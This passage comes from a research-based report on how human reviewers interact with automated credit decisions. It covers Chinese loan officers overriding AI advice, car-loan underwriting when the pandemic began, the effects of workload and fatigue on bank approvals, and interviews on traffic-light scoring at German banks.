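| Wrongful overrides | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 70 | 30 |

The override rate is 6 percent both times, but review adds 20 errors in one case and removes 20 in the other.

These findings are more encouraging than those of the online experiments, in which explanations often made people accept wrong recommendations as well as correct ones. Several differences could explain this. The evaluators assessed loans for a living and saw many more cases than the eight or so in a typical online experiment. They also seem to have used the reasons to look for faults in the recommendation, whereas many online participants probably took an explanation as a sign that the system was reliable.

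The amount of other information available to the evaluator also seems to matter. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025) describes a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company, in which evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both extensive information about the applicant and the machine's explanations. Lu and Zhang argue that the combination led evaluators to rethink their judgments, which reduced gender bias and helped them find connections in the data they had overlooked.

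This makes sense if an explanation is useful mainly for checking against the file. It also suggests that a lender can't expect the same benefit if it replaces the file with a short summary of the engine's reasons.

### Half an hour with the applicant

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers made the company's credit decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 until mid-2023. The company then brought loan officers back to make the final decision with the AI's advice. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24 percent, so the AI could no longer offset a high risk with a higher rate, and competition was pushing the company towards borrowers for whom soft information mattered more.

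The AI uses more than 20,000 variables. It recommends approval or rejection and proposes an amount, an interest rate and a term, even for applicants it would reject. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the customer officer who took the application. The loan officer decides, sets the terms and writes down the reasons.

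The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended rejecting 61 percent of these applicants. On average, the officers lent 161,846 yuan where the AI had proposed 126,947, charged 14.5 percent interest instead of 18.2 percent, and gave borrowers about 25 months to repay instead of 17.

Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with 12,109 under the AI's recommendations. But officers reduced the estimated profit on about 43 percent of the loans. The average gain was only 0.2 percent of the amount the borrower drew, and individual results ranged from a loss of about 24 percent to a gain of about 11 percent after the researchers trimmed the most extreme values.

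### How the study estimated profit under the AI's advice

The company never made the loans that the AI had proposed, so Chen and colleagues had to estimate what these would have earned. They first calculated the actual profit on each loan:

profit = present value of the borrower's payments − amount lent.

Present value means what a later payment is worth on the day of the loan. They then changed the amount and the interest rate to match the AI's proposal and calculated the profit again. The value that the officer added is

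100 × (actual profit − estimated profit under the AI) / amount drawn.

In a worked example from Chen and colleagues, the AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8 percent. The officer approved 200,000 at 13.8 percent, and the borrower drew 100,000. Chen and colleagues assume that with half the limit the borrower would have drawn half as much, 50,000 yuan, and repaid it in the same pattern. The actual profit was 5,933 yuan, compared with an estimated 3,491 under the AI's terms. The officer therefore added 2,442 yuan, or 2.44 percent of the amount drawn.

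The officer's loan earns more here only because it is twice as large as the AI's, which would have earned more per yuan. If the company had lent the other 50,000 yuan to a similar borrower on the AI's terms, it would have earned another 3,491 yuan. The total of 6,982 yuan would have exceeded the officer's result by more than 1,000 yuan. Whether officers add value on average therefore depends partly on whether the company had other good uses for the money.

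Across the whole study, the difference in loan size explained far more of the variation in the value officers added than any of the other three ways they departed from the AI. Larger loans also look safer at this company than they would elsewhere, because it nearly always recovers at least the principal. Its collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates, and China does not allow personal bankruptcy. About 16 percent of the loans had a payment more than ten days late, but few ended in a real loss. Doubling a loan to add value would be much riskier at a lender that loses the principal when borrowers default.

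For applicants the AI rejected, Chen and colleagues assume the company would have lent the money to others at the previous month's average interest rate. But they base the repayments on the rejected applicant's own record, so the estimate doesn't show whether the AI was right to reject that person.

Some of the assumptions could favour the AI instead. Borrowers might have refused its higher interest rates and gone to a competitor, in which case the company would have earned nothing from them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that officers may have lowered rates for this reason.

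The study also includes only approved loans, because Chinese privacy rules prevent the company from keeping information about applicants it rejected. The company told the researchers that officers rarely reject someone the AI would approve. Chen and colleagues conclude that the missing applications are ones that both the AI and the officer rejected, and that leaving them out does not affect the comparison. But the omission matters for testing review, because if the AI wrongly rejected an applicant and the officer agreed, the officer's failure to catch the error is missing from the data.

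The average is therefore weak evidence that these officers improved on the AI. Differences between groups of loans are more informative, because a flaw that affects every estimate similarly would largely cancel out in the comparison.

### Soft information, hometown ties and targets

Chen and colleagues wanted to find out which of the officers' decisions used soft information, so they had research assistants label the topics in 2,000 of the officers' written comments and trained a language model on these to label the rest. One officer explained that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now complete. Another noted that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. A credit model might have data on the debts, but probably not on the renovation or the daughters' intentions.

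For each loan feature, the table shows the difference in the value officers added between loans with the feature and loans without it, in percentage points of the amount drawn. On 1 July 2024 the company changed how it evaluated officers, so the table also shows each half of the year separately.

| Feature of the loan | All of 2024 | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment discusses business prospects | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
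| Comment mentions family support | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Client or acquaintance recommended the borrower | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Customer officer works in a remote area | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer is behind on approvals that day | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
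| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Officer approved the loan close to a holiday | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

Soft information was associated with slightly better decisions, with differences of less than half a percentage point over the full year. Officers who wrote about a borrower's family may have been more careful with the whole application, which could explain the differences instead. Officers also wrote these comments to justify approvals, so some may describe what an officer wanted to believe.

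Officers did worse with borrowers from their own province, even though a shared background might have helped them learn more about the borrower. Chen and colleagues attribute this to favouritism, such as a lower interest rate, and the result for remote areas to weaker supervision. Loan officers are supposed to visit the customer officers who submit applications, to discourage them from misrepresenting borrowers, but they probably visit distant ones less often.

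The number of approved loans was an important target for officers, and a large screen in the meeting room showed them each other's progress in real time. Chen and colleagues counted officers as under pressure if they had approved fewer loans so far that day than their peers' median over the same hours in the previous week. Officers were under pressure on 41 percent of the loans, and they added less value to those loans. If an officer approves a doubtful borrower to catch up, the record will show an override with written reasons, which looks like a real challenge to the model.

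The largest loss was on borrowers who already had loans from other lenders. Weighing several debts against each other means processing recorded data, which the AI does better. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research by Liu on another Chinese small-business lender, where loan officers used less of the recorded information than a machine-learning model did and gave more weight to the most noticeable items. The result also fits the American car loans, where people did worst relative to the model on borrowers with high debts and low scores.

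Chen and colleagues treat it as a sign of algorithm aversion when officers request documents that the AI had already processed. This reading is doubtful, because reviewers catch data entry errors by opening the original documents. Officers may also request more documents when something about an application already looks wrong. When Chen and colleagues included all their measures in one analysis, the effect of these requests shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

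### The pay change of July 2024

Until July 2024, the officers received a salary and a bonus, and their evaluations did not explicitly consider how well their loans performed. Afterwards, the company gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on the officer's loans from the previous 12 months.

Officers seem to have become more careful in some ways. The loss on borrowers from their own province fell from 1.57 to 0.31 points, and the loss in remote areas fell by a similar proportion. Comments about family support became a better sign of a good decision. When defaults affect their evaluation, officers have more to lose by doing a favour for someone from home or recording a hopeful story about a borrower's children.

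Other problems got worse. Officers lost more value when they were behind on approvals, unsurprisingly, since the number of approvals still counted for half of their evaluation. They also did worse with borrowers who had other loans. Chen and colleagues think officers relied less on the AI once they were answerable for the results. If so, making people accountable can lead them to trust their own judgment more in cases where it is worse than the machine's. Decisions at peak hours, which had been as good as others in the first half of the year, also became worse.

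The evidence for this is fairly weak, because every officer changed to the new system on the same day and there was no comparison group. Around the same time, the company separated the loan officers' department from the one that brings in applications, which could also have reduced the pressure to approve. The study also leaves out loans that were still outstanding when the researchers collected the data, which probably removed more of the later loans than the earlier ones.

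### Car loans when the pandemic began

A model learns from past borrowers, so it may fail when conditions change suddenly. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) compares automated and human underwriting of American car loans before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

The lenders did not assign applications at random, and the ones that people handled were generally different from those that software approved. Khoei therefore looked for credit scores at which the use of automation jumped. At Nissan's finance company, the share of loans with automated underwriting rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen's, it rose by 20 points at 660 and by 24 points at 700. Borrowers who score 719 and 721 should be much alike, so a sudden difference in their default rates probably comes from the underwriting. In simplified form,

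effect of automation = jump in default rate / jump in share automated.

For example, if defaults rose by 0.8 percentage points where automation rose by 8 percentage points, the estimated effect would be 10 percentage points. Khoei used 179,968 loans within 20 points of these scores to estimate how this effect changed when the pandemic began.

Before the pandemic, automated and human-underwritten loans had similar default rates. Afterwards, automated loans were more likely to default, by 3.6 percentage points within 12 months, 9.1 points within 24 months and 14.3 points within 36 months. The last figure is surprisingly large, since only 2.7 percent of all loans in the sample defaulted within 36 months. It applies only to borrowers near the cut-offs whose score determined whether software or a person underwrote the loan. Calculating it also involves dividing by a small jump in the share of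 automated loans at the cut-offs, which can magnify errors, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

A second comparison found smaller effects in the same direction. At lenders that relied entirely on automation, the 36-month default rate rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to lenders that also used loan officers. The increase in early defaults was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or loans that were large relative to the car's value.

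Khoei argues that human underwriters noticed what was happening and became more cautious. They could discount credit scores that government relief had temporarily raised, and watch for industries that were laying people off. The loan records don't show what underwriters were thinking, but they show that human-underwritten loans became smaller and shorter relative to automated ones. Lenders also raised interest rates on automated loans, which may have caused some of the extra defaults.

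An earlier draft of *When Models Fail*, from July 2025, used only 13,924 loans, and its data ended in September 2020. It found that automated underwriting had been better before the pandemic and that loan terms had not changed afterwards. Both versions found that automated underwriting got worse relative to people, so that result is better supported than the explanation for it.

These underwriters worked much like the reviewer of an open referral. They received applications that fell outside the rules for automatic approval or had inconsistent data, and they judged them independently, without seeing all the factors that the algorithm had used. They could therefore reach a different decision without first noticing that the algorithm had become unreliable.

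Their caution may also have turned away people who would have repaid, but Khoei's data can't show how many because the data include only loans that lenders made.

Few applicants benefited from the underwriters' judgment, because lenders that used both methods reduced the automated share of their loans by only 2.6 percentage points. Khoei attributes the small reduction to a shortage of underwriters, who take a long time to hire and train. The difference in defaults later narrowed, probably because lenders updated their models with data from the pandemic. Underwriters seem to have been most useful before that data existed, and a lender that had already dismissed them could not have rehired them in time.

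### Conditions for real challenge

Across these studies, people did best when they had information that the model lacked. Suppliers knew more about firms with no public accounts, the Chinese officers could ask about a renovation, and underwriters in 2020 could read about layoffs. People did worst when they reworked data that the model already had, as with borrowers who owed money to several lenders. A bank should therefore refer Dana's application if the reviewer can learn something new, for example by asking about a gap in employment; a score of 668 alone is a weaker reason.

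New information takes time to collect. The Chinese officers approved an average of about 790 loans each in 2024, or roughly three per working day, and also handled the applications they rejected. Sam handles 140 files a day and could not meet the applicants. If a bank can't give its reviewers time to learn anything new, it has less reason to expect them to improve on the engine.

Reviewers who receive a recommendation also need to see the reasons for it and enough of the file to check those reasons. The evaluators in Wang and colleagues' study used the reasons to find recommendations that did not make sense. The car-loan underwriters managed without seeing any reasons during the pandemic, but they were making their own decisions and had no recommendation to check. A bank could reasonably hide the engine's reasoning in an open referral, at least until the reviewer has made a first judgment.

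Reviewers need to be selective about when they disagree with the AI. The Chinese officers approved thousands of applicants whom the AI would have rejected, so they clearly had the authority to disagree and used it, but they lowered the estimated profit on more than two loans in five. A bank that wants reviewers to challenge the AI effectively could tell them which signs justify an override, such as reasons that contradict each other or a document that contradicts the data. It should not ask them to override more often.

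Incentives determine what reviewers use their discretion for. An approval target rewards bad approvals as well as good ones, and a penalty for defaults makes declining the safe choice. The Chinese company combined the two, which at least gave officers a reason to avoid both bad loans and wrong declines. If a bank penalises defaults but does not count approvals, a reviewer gains nothing by approving an applicant the engine wrongly declined. The bank could reward reviewers for reversing a decline when the file proves it was wrong.

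## Workload, review time and fatigue in bank records

The calculations on referral volume assumed that reviewers catch fewer errors when they have less time for each file. Bank records offer some evidence on this, because many systems log when an officer receives an application and when they decide it. Researchers have used these logs to compare decisions on busy and quiet days, and at different hours of the day.

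### Time-stamped reviews at a Chinese bank

*Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses 145,982 applications for personal and small-business loans, decided by 92 loan officers at the headquarters of one of China's largest banks between April 2013 and April 2014. A local branch had already collected the documents and set the amount, term and interest rate. The officers only had to approve or reject each application, and they approved 34 percent.

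The application form was 10 to 20 pages long and came with a credit report of about 10 pages. Supporting documents could add hundreds more. The median review took 18 minutes, measured as the time between an officer's consecutive decisions, excluding lunch hours and days off. Officers typically handled between 10 and 27 applications a day. They worked overtime on more than 60 percent of the busiest days and about 20 percent of the quietest, but still had less time for each application on busy days.

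Officers told Huang and colleagues that they used a few labels on the form to decide how long to spend on an application. Two labels concerned social status: whether the applicant worked in the public sector, and whether the applicant was a local resident or a migrant worker. Four concerned economic status: an employment certificate, an income certificate, regular pay and home ownership. Self-employed people could not supply an employment certificate that the bank would accept, however good their accounts were. The researchers combined the labels into one measure for each type of status and split applicants into higher and lower groups on each.

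### When it pays to read the file

Huang and colleagues explain the officers' behaviour with a model in which attention has a cost. For each yuan lent, the officer expects a profit of

(1 − *p*) × *r* − *p* − *D*,

where *p* is the applicant's probability of default and *r* is the interest rate. *D* is the officer's distaste for lending to the applicant's group, which is zero for an unprejudiced officer. The labels show the group's average default rate at no cost. To find out how this applicant differs from the average, the officer has to read the file, which costs *c* in time and effort.

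The officer can approve unread, reject unread, or read the file and then decide. Reading is worthwhile only if it is likely enough to change the decision. In Huang and colleagues' illustration, the interest rate is 10 percent, *D* is zero, *c* is 2 percent of the loan, and applicants' default rates vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. With these values, the officer approves unread if the group's average default rate is below about 5.8 percent, rejects unread if it is above about 12.4 percent, and reads the files in between.

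Suppose a busy day raises the cost of attention to 3 percent of the loan. The officer then reads only the files of applicants from groups with default rates between about 8.1 and 10.1 percent. The officer now approves applicants from a group with a 7 percent default rate and rejects those from a group with an 11 percent rate, without reading either group's files.

This can happen even if the officer is not prejudiced, and it may be sensible for an officer with too many files. But a good applicant from the 11 percent group loses the chance to show that they are creditworthy.

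### Separating workload from an officer's own pace

Simply comparing busy and quiet days could be misleading. An officer who wants to go home might reject many applications in an hour, and the log would then show a busy day with many rejections, although nobody had imposed a heavy workload. Huang and colleagues therefore used two instruments, sources of variation in workload that should have no other connection with the decision.

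One instrument is the number of applications that a central algorithm assigned to the officer that day and over the previous three working days. Officers could not control these assignments, and a supervisor might speak to them if they left a backlog for more than two or three days. Employees said the algorithm randomly matched officers with groups of applications, such as those from a particular branch. The bank did not disclose the algorithm, but Huang and colleagues found no link between the number of applications assigned and the applicants' recorded credit quality.

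The other instrument counts only applications from outside the applicant's province. On a day when many applications arrive from Guangdong, an officer has less time to review one from Sichuan, and the surge is unrelated to the Sichuan applicant's finances.

The table shows the change from the least busy to the busiest tenth. "Actual" workload is the number of applications the officer handled, and "assigned" workload uses the central algorithm's assignments. Changes in approval rates are in percentage points.

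| Applicants | Review time, actual workload | Review time, assigned workload | Approval rate, actual workload | Approval rate, assigned workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower social status | −41% | −20% | −8.1 | −3.6 |
| Higher social status | −31% | −9% | −1.8 | +4.5 |
| Lower economic status | −41% | −19% | −9.9 | −2.7 |
| Higher economic status | −31% | −9% | +3.6 | +9.0 |

Huang and colleagues report larger falls in review time for actual workload, of 52 to 53 percent for the lower-status groups and 37 to 38 percent for the higher-status groups. They treat differences in logarithms as percentages, which overstates large falls, so the table shows converted figures.

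As actual workload rose, approvals of lower-status applicants fell by 39 to 45 percent of their average rate, while approvals of higher-status applicants hardly changed. The effects of assigned workload on lower-status applicants were less than half as large, partly because assigned workload varies less and perhaps also because some officers chose to work quickly and reject many applications. The estimates for assigned workload are therefore a better guide to what happens when a bank gives its staff more files.

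Heavier assigned workloads also raised approval rates for higher-status applicants, by 4.5 to 9 percentage points. The instrument based on other provinces gave similar results for approvals. The model predicts that reviewers will approve applications without reading them only for very favourable groups, and Huang and colleagues had expected few such cases.

When officers rejected higher-status applicants, they more often recorded a reason that implied extra checking, such as inconsistent answers from a reference they had phoned. For lower-status applicants, they more often recorded a stock reason, such as too much debt. This difference grew when officers were busier.

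Huang and colleagues had no data on defaults, so they could not count how many of the extra rejections were mistakes. Some could have been, since many rejected lower-status applicants had better recorded credit quality than the median approved higher-status applicant. If similar applicants get different decisions depending on the officer's workload, some decisions must be wrong on either the busy days or the quiet ones.

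The bank could have reduced the problem by dividing applications more evenly among its existing officers. Huang and colleagues show that, in their model, an even division is best for the lender. An officer with a long queue leaves files unread that a colleague with a short queue would have had time to read.

### Approvals through the day in a restructuring department

In *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, Baer and Schnall (2021) looked at the time of day rather than the number of files. Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions tires people and pushes them towards the easiest option.

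Baer and Schnall's data come from a large bank that logged 95,041 requests to restructure business loans in March 2016, usually from customers struggling to keep up their payments. An algorithm decided the 64,950 requests with straightforward risk profiles, and the bank referred the other 30,091 (32 percent) to credit officers. Customers or bank staff cancelled 297 of these, and the officers decided the rest. Baer and Schnall left out 3,293 decisions by staff from other departments who helped only occasionally, because they could not follow those people's work through a day.

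The remaining 26,501 decisions came from 30 full-time officers. They averaged 46 decisions a day, with a range from 1 to 134. An officer who makes 134 decisions in a ten-hour day has about four and a half minutes for each. The officers approved 40 percent of requests, so Baer and Schnall treat rejection as the default answer.

They estimated how the chance of approval changed with the hour, after adjusting for the officer, the size of the loan and the company, the credit rating and other recorded risks. For a typical request, the results were:

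| Time of decision | Estimated approval rate |
|---|---|
| Before 11:00 | 36.3% |
| 11:00–11:59 | 33.2% |
| 12:00–12:59 | 32.3% |
| 13:00–13:59 | 32.1% |
| 14:00–14:59 | 34.0% |
| 15:00–15:59 | 36.5% |
| 16:00–16:59 | 35.5% |
| 17:00 or later | 32.5% |

Officers usually took lunch at some point between 13:00 and 15:00. Approvals fell before then, recovered during the afternoon and fell again after 17:00.

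To put a price on this, Baer and Schnall estimated that officers would have approved 569 more requests if they had decided every case as they did before 11:00. They then used the following year's repayment records to estimate each customer's chance of repaying the overdue amount with and without approval. The gain to the bank is the sum, over the 569 requests, of

(chance of repayment if approved − chance if rejected) × loan amount.

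The extra chances of repayment add up to about 32 more repaid loans and a gain of $509,023 for the month, more than nine times an officer's average monthly salary.

This sum is less reliable than the hourly pattern. Fifty-three percent of customers whose requests officers approved repaid, compared with 39 percent of the others, but officers presumably approved the customers who looked more likely to repay. Baer and Schnall could adjust for recorded risks but not for anything else the officers noticed in the file. They also did not subtract what the bank gives up by agreeing to easier terms. The gain is about $16,000 for each extra loan repaid, but the median balance was $3,570, so larger loans must account for much of the gain.

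### Case order, decision time and fatigue

Critics of a well-known study of Israeli judges, who seemed to grant parole more often after a break, objected that the judges might have arranged their cases by difficulty. The bank officers in Baer and Schnall's study could not do this, because a workflow system set the order of cases and distributed those of similar size at random among officers of the same seniority. Baer and Schnall also found that the hour of the decision did not predict repayment, apart from a weak result for 15:00 to 15:59, so the midday requests were probably no riskier than the others.

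The other objection is that approvals may take longer than rejections, so someone with ten minutes left before lunch may finish a quick rejection and leave a likely approval until afterwards. Approvals did take longer at the bank, averaging 12.9 minutes compared with 11.2 for rejections. But when Baer and Schnall added the time spent on each case to their model, that time made no significant difference to the chance of approval, and most of the midday fall in approvals remained.

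Their replies make it more likely that the officers' behaviour changed during the day, but not necessarily because of fatigue. The system did not record breaks, and an officer hurrying to get to lunch or home could produce the same pattern without being tired.

A larger study outside banking found no fatigue effect. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, examined 231,076 calls to nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, and fixed their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the data. In the early afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift had worked 6.5 hours on average, while colleagues starting the afternoon shift had worked about half an hour. Both groups took calls from the same pool of patients. The nurses who had worked longer were no more likely to give their usual urgency rating or to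 choose a higher one as a precaution. In each main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely under no effect as under the predicted effect.

In an earlier sample of calls, Andersson and colleagues had found that ratings changed with the time of day in a pattern that looked like fatigue. They did not trust this result, because the mix of patients also changes through the day. Baer and Schnall relied on time of day, but their check on repayment makes a changing mix of customers a less likely explanation. Reading a company's file is also different work from a six- or seven-minute phone call, so the nurses' results may not carry over. But there is little other evidence from finance to compare them with. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 studies, only five of them on financial analysis.

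The evidence that workload changes lending decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence that fatigue does. A lender that gives tired reviewers more breaks but still allows them only three minutes per file would be addressing the less certain of the two problems.

### Busy officers at a credit union

Busy officers at a US credit union seem to have misread information they already had, whereas the Chinese officers gave some applicants less attention. *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018) examines 49,680 car loans, personal loans and mortgages made between 2005 and 2008. The credit union's guidelines, which came from automated risk scoring, recommended rejecting applicants with a credit score below 620 or debt payments above 45 percent of income. Officers could override the guidelines if they recorded why, and about 80 percent of the loans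 departed from them in some way.

Staff wrote notes about their conversations with customers. Campbell and colleagues measured soft information as the share of words in these notes about matters such as the borrower's family, job or feelings, or the employee's own judgment. Loans with more soft information usually turned out better. The researchers counted a day as busy if an officer's word count was in the top quarter for that officer in that three-month period.

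Soft information stopped helping on busy days. The effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in soft information on the chance that a borrower fell behind within 18 months was 1.9 percentage points higher on busy days than on other days. The average chance was 15.1 percent. Borrowers approved on busy days with a lot of soft information were more likely to fall behind than those approved on busy days with none.

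The officers' use of credit scores and debt ratios did not get worse on busy days. This is plausible, since reading a score takes almost no time, but judging whether a borrower's explanation for losing a job is convincing takes some thought. The officers also seem to have been unaware that they judged such soft information less well when busy, because they relied on it just as much and did not charge more interest to cover the risk.

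Word count is a questionable measure of workload, because officers may write longer notes about complicated borrowers. But officers also made more grammatical mistakes on these days, which suggests that they were less attentive. Campbell and colleagues found a similar effect for loans made after 4 p.m. on Fridays or on Saturdays, a measure that does not depend on the notes.

Inattention had a weaker effect among officers with more experience at the credit union. Across the biases Campbell and colleagues studied, the harm was also smaller when the approving officer had written most of the notes. Reviewers of referred applications usually lack that advantage, because someone else has dealt with the applicant. The study covers only loans the credit union made.

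### Refinancing in the house-buying season

More recent evidence comes from American mortgages, where researchers could observe both denials and defaults. *Mortgage Seasonality, Capacity Constraints, and Lender Responses* (Jo and Liu, 2024) uses confidential application data from 2018 to 2022. Americans buy more homes in spring and summer, and lenders cannot easily change the number of trained staff to match. People apply to refinance mostly when interest rates fall, so the buying season makes staff busier for reasons unrelated to refinance applicants.

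When seasonal demand for purchase loans was 10 percent above its annual average, the denial rate for refinancing was 0.47 percentage points higher. Demand is roughly 15 percent above average in spring and 25 percent below it in midwinter, so the denial rate would be nearly 2 points higher in spring than in midwinter. Lenders that specialised in refinancing did not deny more applicants in the buying season. This supports the workload explanation, because purchase loans were a smaller part of their work.

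The seasonal effect was larger for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants. Jo and Liu estimate that lenders denied about 4,200 more Black and 3,100 more Hispanic refinance applicants over the five years than they would have if the effect had been the same as for white applicants. They suspect that busy lenders use their discretion differently with marginal applicants, but call their evidence suggestive.

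Mortgages made in the busy season were more likely to default. If busy lenders had simply become more cautious, those loans should have been safer. The lenders seem to have turned down more people without getting better at choosing whom to turn down. This finding fills part of the gap left by the Chinese study, but it compares seasons rather than individual officers' workloads, and people who borrow in June may differ from those who borrow in December in ways the data do not capture.

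### Which answer was easiest

Overload led officers to reject some requests quickly and approve others quickly. At the Chinese bank, officers could reject a migrant worker without an income certificate, or approve a public employee who owned a home, after a glance at the form. In the restructuring department, officers rejected three in five requests, and rejections became more common around midday.

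Incentives can push loan officers towards approval. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) describes an experiment in which a bank began to pay some loan officers by the volume of loans they made. These officers made 31 percent more loans and gave more weight to hard information, such as credit scores. Their borrowers looked no riskier on paper, but the default rate rose by 24 percent. The bank did not change the officers' workload, but a busy officer paid by volume would have little reason to choose a quick rejection.

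Officers can also put off work. *Barriers to Reentry*, a study of mortgage refinancing, uses the number of unfinished applications assigned to a loan officer to predict delays in closing a loan. The Chinese officers were less able to put off work because their supervisors watched the backlog.

### From first decisions to reviews of an algorithm

The officers in the Chinese study made the first decision on each application. China had no equivalent of the American FICO credit score at the time, and the officers received no recommendation. These results therefore do not show that busy reviewers accept an algorithm's recommendations without checking them.

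The attention model can be extended to include an engine's recommendation, which gives a reviewer information about an applicant that takes no effort to get, much like the labels on the Chinese form. Suppose reviewers believe that 7 percent of the applicants an engine recommends approving would default, and 11 percent of those it recommends declining. With the illustrative values used earlier, they would read both kinds of file on a quiet day. On a busy day, when attention costs 3 percent of the loan, they would accept both recommendations without reading the files. Bartolucci and Vivo reach a similar result for people who check AI drafts in a congested queue. Both arguments are theoretical and are not based on bank data.

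A busy reviewer might also ignore the engine's recommendation. For example, a reviewer used to rejecting people without an employment certificate could quickly reject a self-employed applicant even though the engine recommended approval. The log would record this as an override.

Evidence from the credit union partly supports this concern. Its officers often departed from score-based guidelines, and the soft information they used to justify those departures was less reliable on busy days. In the study by Chen and colleagues, officers who had an AI's advice made worse decisions at peak hours after their evaluations changed. Blind agreement with the software was not the main problem in either case.

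The Chinese results apply most directly to open referrals such as Dana's, where the engine gives no recommendation. A reviewer with 18 minutes could look into the reasons for a score of 668, while one with three minutes may base the decision on the score itself or on whether Dana owns a home. When the engine does give a recommendation, agreeing may be quickest, especially if only reviewers who disagree have to write down a reason.

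## Interviews with lenders and enforcement cases

Bank records can show how long a reviewer spent on a file, but not whether the reviewer understood the automated system or felt free to disagree with it. Researchers can ask lenders' staff about both. When something goes wrong, regulators and courts can also obtain internal messages, written policies and sworn testimony.

### Traffic lights at German banks

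In *Crediting Humans* (2025), Züger, Mahlow and colleagues studied how German banks decide on consumer loans of up to about €1 million. Thirteen experts from banks, credit bureaus, research, consumer advocacy and other non-profit groups first discussed the process at a roundtable. The researchers then held 13 interviews with 19 people. Ten worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management to auditing and IT. The other nine included debt counsellors, a financial researcher, and staff from the credit bureau SCHUFA and the German financial regulator, BaFin.

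The banks' software combines the applicant's data with a bureau score and shows its recommendation as a traffic light. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the software couldn't reach a clear answer, so a risk analyst reviews the application.

The analyst has a lot of freedom on yellow cases. Züger and colleagues compare the work to a fresh assessment of the applicant's finances, which can include extra criteria and is largely independent of the software. Dana's score of 668 would probably produce a yellow light. But a yellow light refers the case to the analyst without a recommendation that the analyst could overturn, so freedom on yellow cases is not evidence that anyone challenges the green and red lights.

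An error behind a green or red light is harder to correct. According to HIIG, front-desk staff can see the credit scores, but when the data are clear they have no authority to decide, except to arrange an individual solution for an unusual case. If a mistyped income produces a red light, the adviser has to notice the mistake and then find someone who can act on it. A credit risk expert did describe analysts who approved loans despite a poor rating or refused them despite a good one, but Züger and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

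### Applicants who do not fit the form

Staff can also bypass the software and process an application manually. One adviser described a couple in which the man had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months and the payment easily covered the time until then, but the software treated him as having no income. Another banker recalled a colleague suggesting manual processing for parents on parental leave who wanted a home loan.

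The data entered in these cases was correct, but the form had no field for the fact that mattered, so checking the income figure against the documents would not have corrected the decision. Züger and colleagues propose adding "special case handling" to the roles that legal scholars have described for people who oversee automated systems. This role is consistent with the field studies, in which people did best when they had information that the model lacked.

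The manual route usually depends on a conversation. A banking expert complained that online application forms have no free-text box, so applicants cannot explain unusual circumstances. Züger and colleagues worry that further automation could leave only applicants to supply or check the data. The manual route would then be least available at the lenders that rely most on software.

Manual judgment can also hurt applicants. An adviser said colleagues in the credit department had turned down a sound business customer because the bank had once seen a default in the same industry. A financial researcher had heard a lender's representative say that the bank would refuse a consumer loan if an employee had a bad gut feeling, even when everything else looked good.

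### What affects a reviewer's willingness to disagree

Züger and colleagues identify seven factors that directly influence staff and seven more factors in the technology. Several of these are relevant to whether a reviewer will challenge the software.

Staff often did not know what kind of system they were using. Employees who worked closely with it called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules. Some people directly involved in lending greatly overestimated what it could do. If the software declines the parents on leave, an adviser who thinks it has learned from thousands of similar families may assume the risk is real, while one who knows it only compares this month's income with a minimum can see why the decision is wrong.

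UK financial firms report the same problem as German banks. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 46 percent of firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood the AI they had, and 34 percent said they understood it completely. Firms mostly attributed their partial understanding to models bought from other companies.

Züger and colleagues expect bank staff to be more cautious when promotion or a bonus depends on accurate forecasts than when it depends on the amount lent. Staff who fear serious consequences for a wrong decision may examine a case for longer but be less willing to depart from the system's recommendation. A reviewer with three minutes per file cannot take longer, so fear would probably just make them agree with the system more often. Staff will also report fewer problems if the bank discourages criticism of the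 system or does not count discrimination as an error.

Züger and colleagues stress that freedom to decide does not guarantee better decisions. Their study can't show how much any of these factors matters, because they did not compare interviewees' accounts with actual decisions or test the process against full automation.

Interviewees may also describe their own work inaccurately. The credit risk expert's insistence that "people make the decisions" may be correct, but participants in the Joint Research Centre experiment who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than other participants. Reviewers who are mistaken about what their software is could easily be mistaken about its influence on them. None of the people quoted in the study is identified as a risk analyst, so some of the evidence about analysts' freedom may come from people who observe their work.

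### How many systems have a person in the decision

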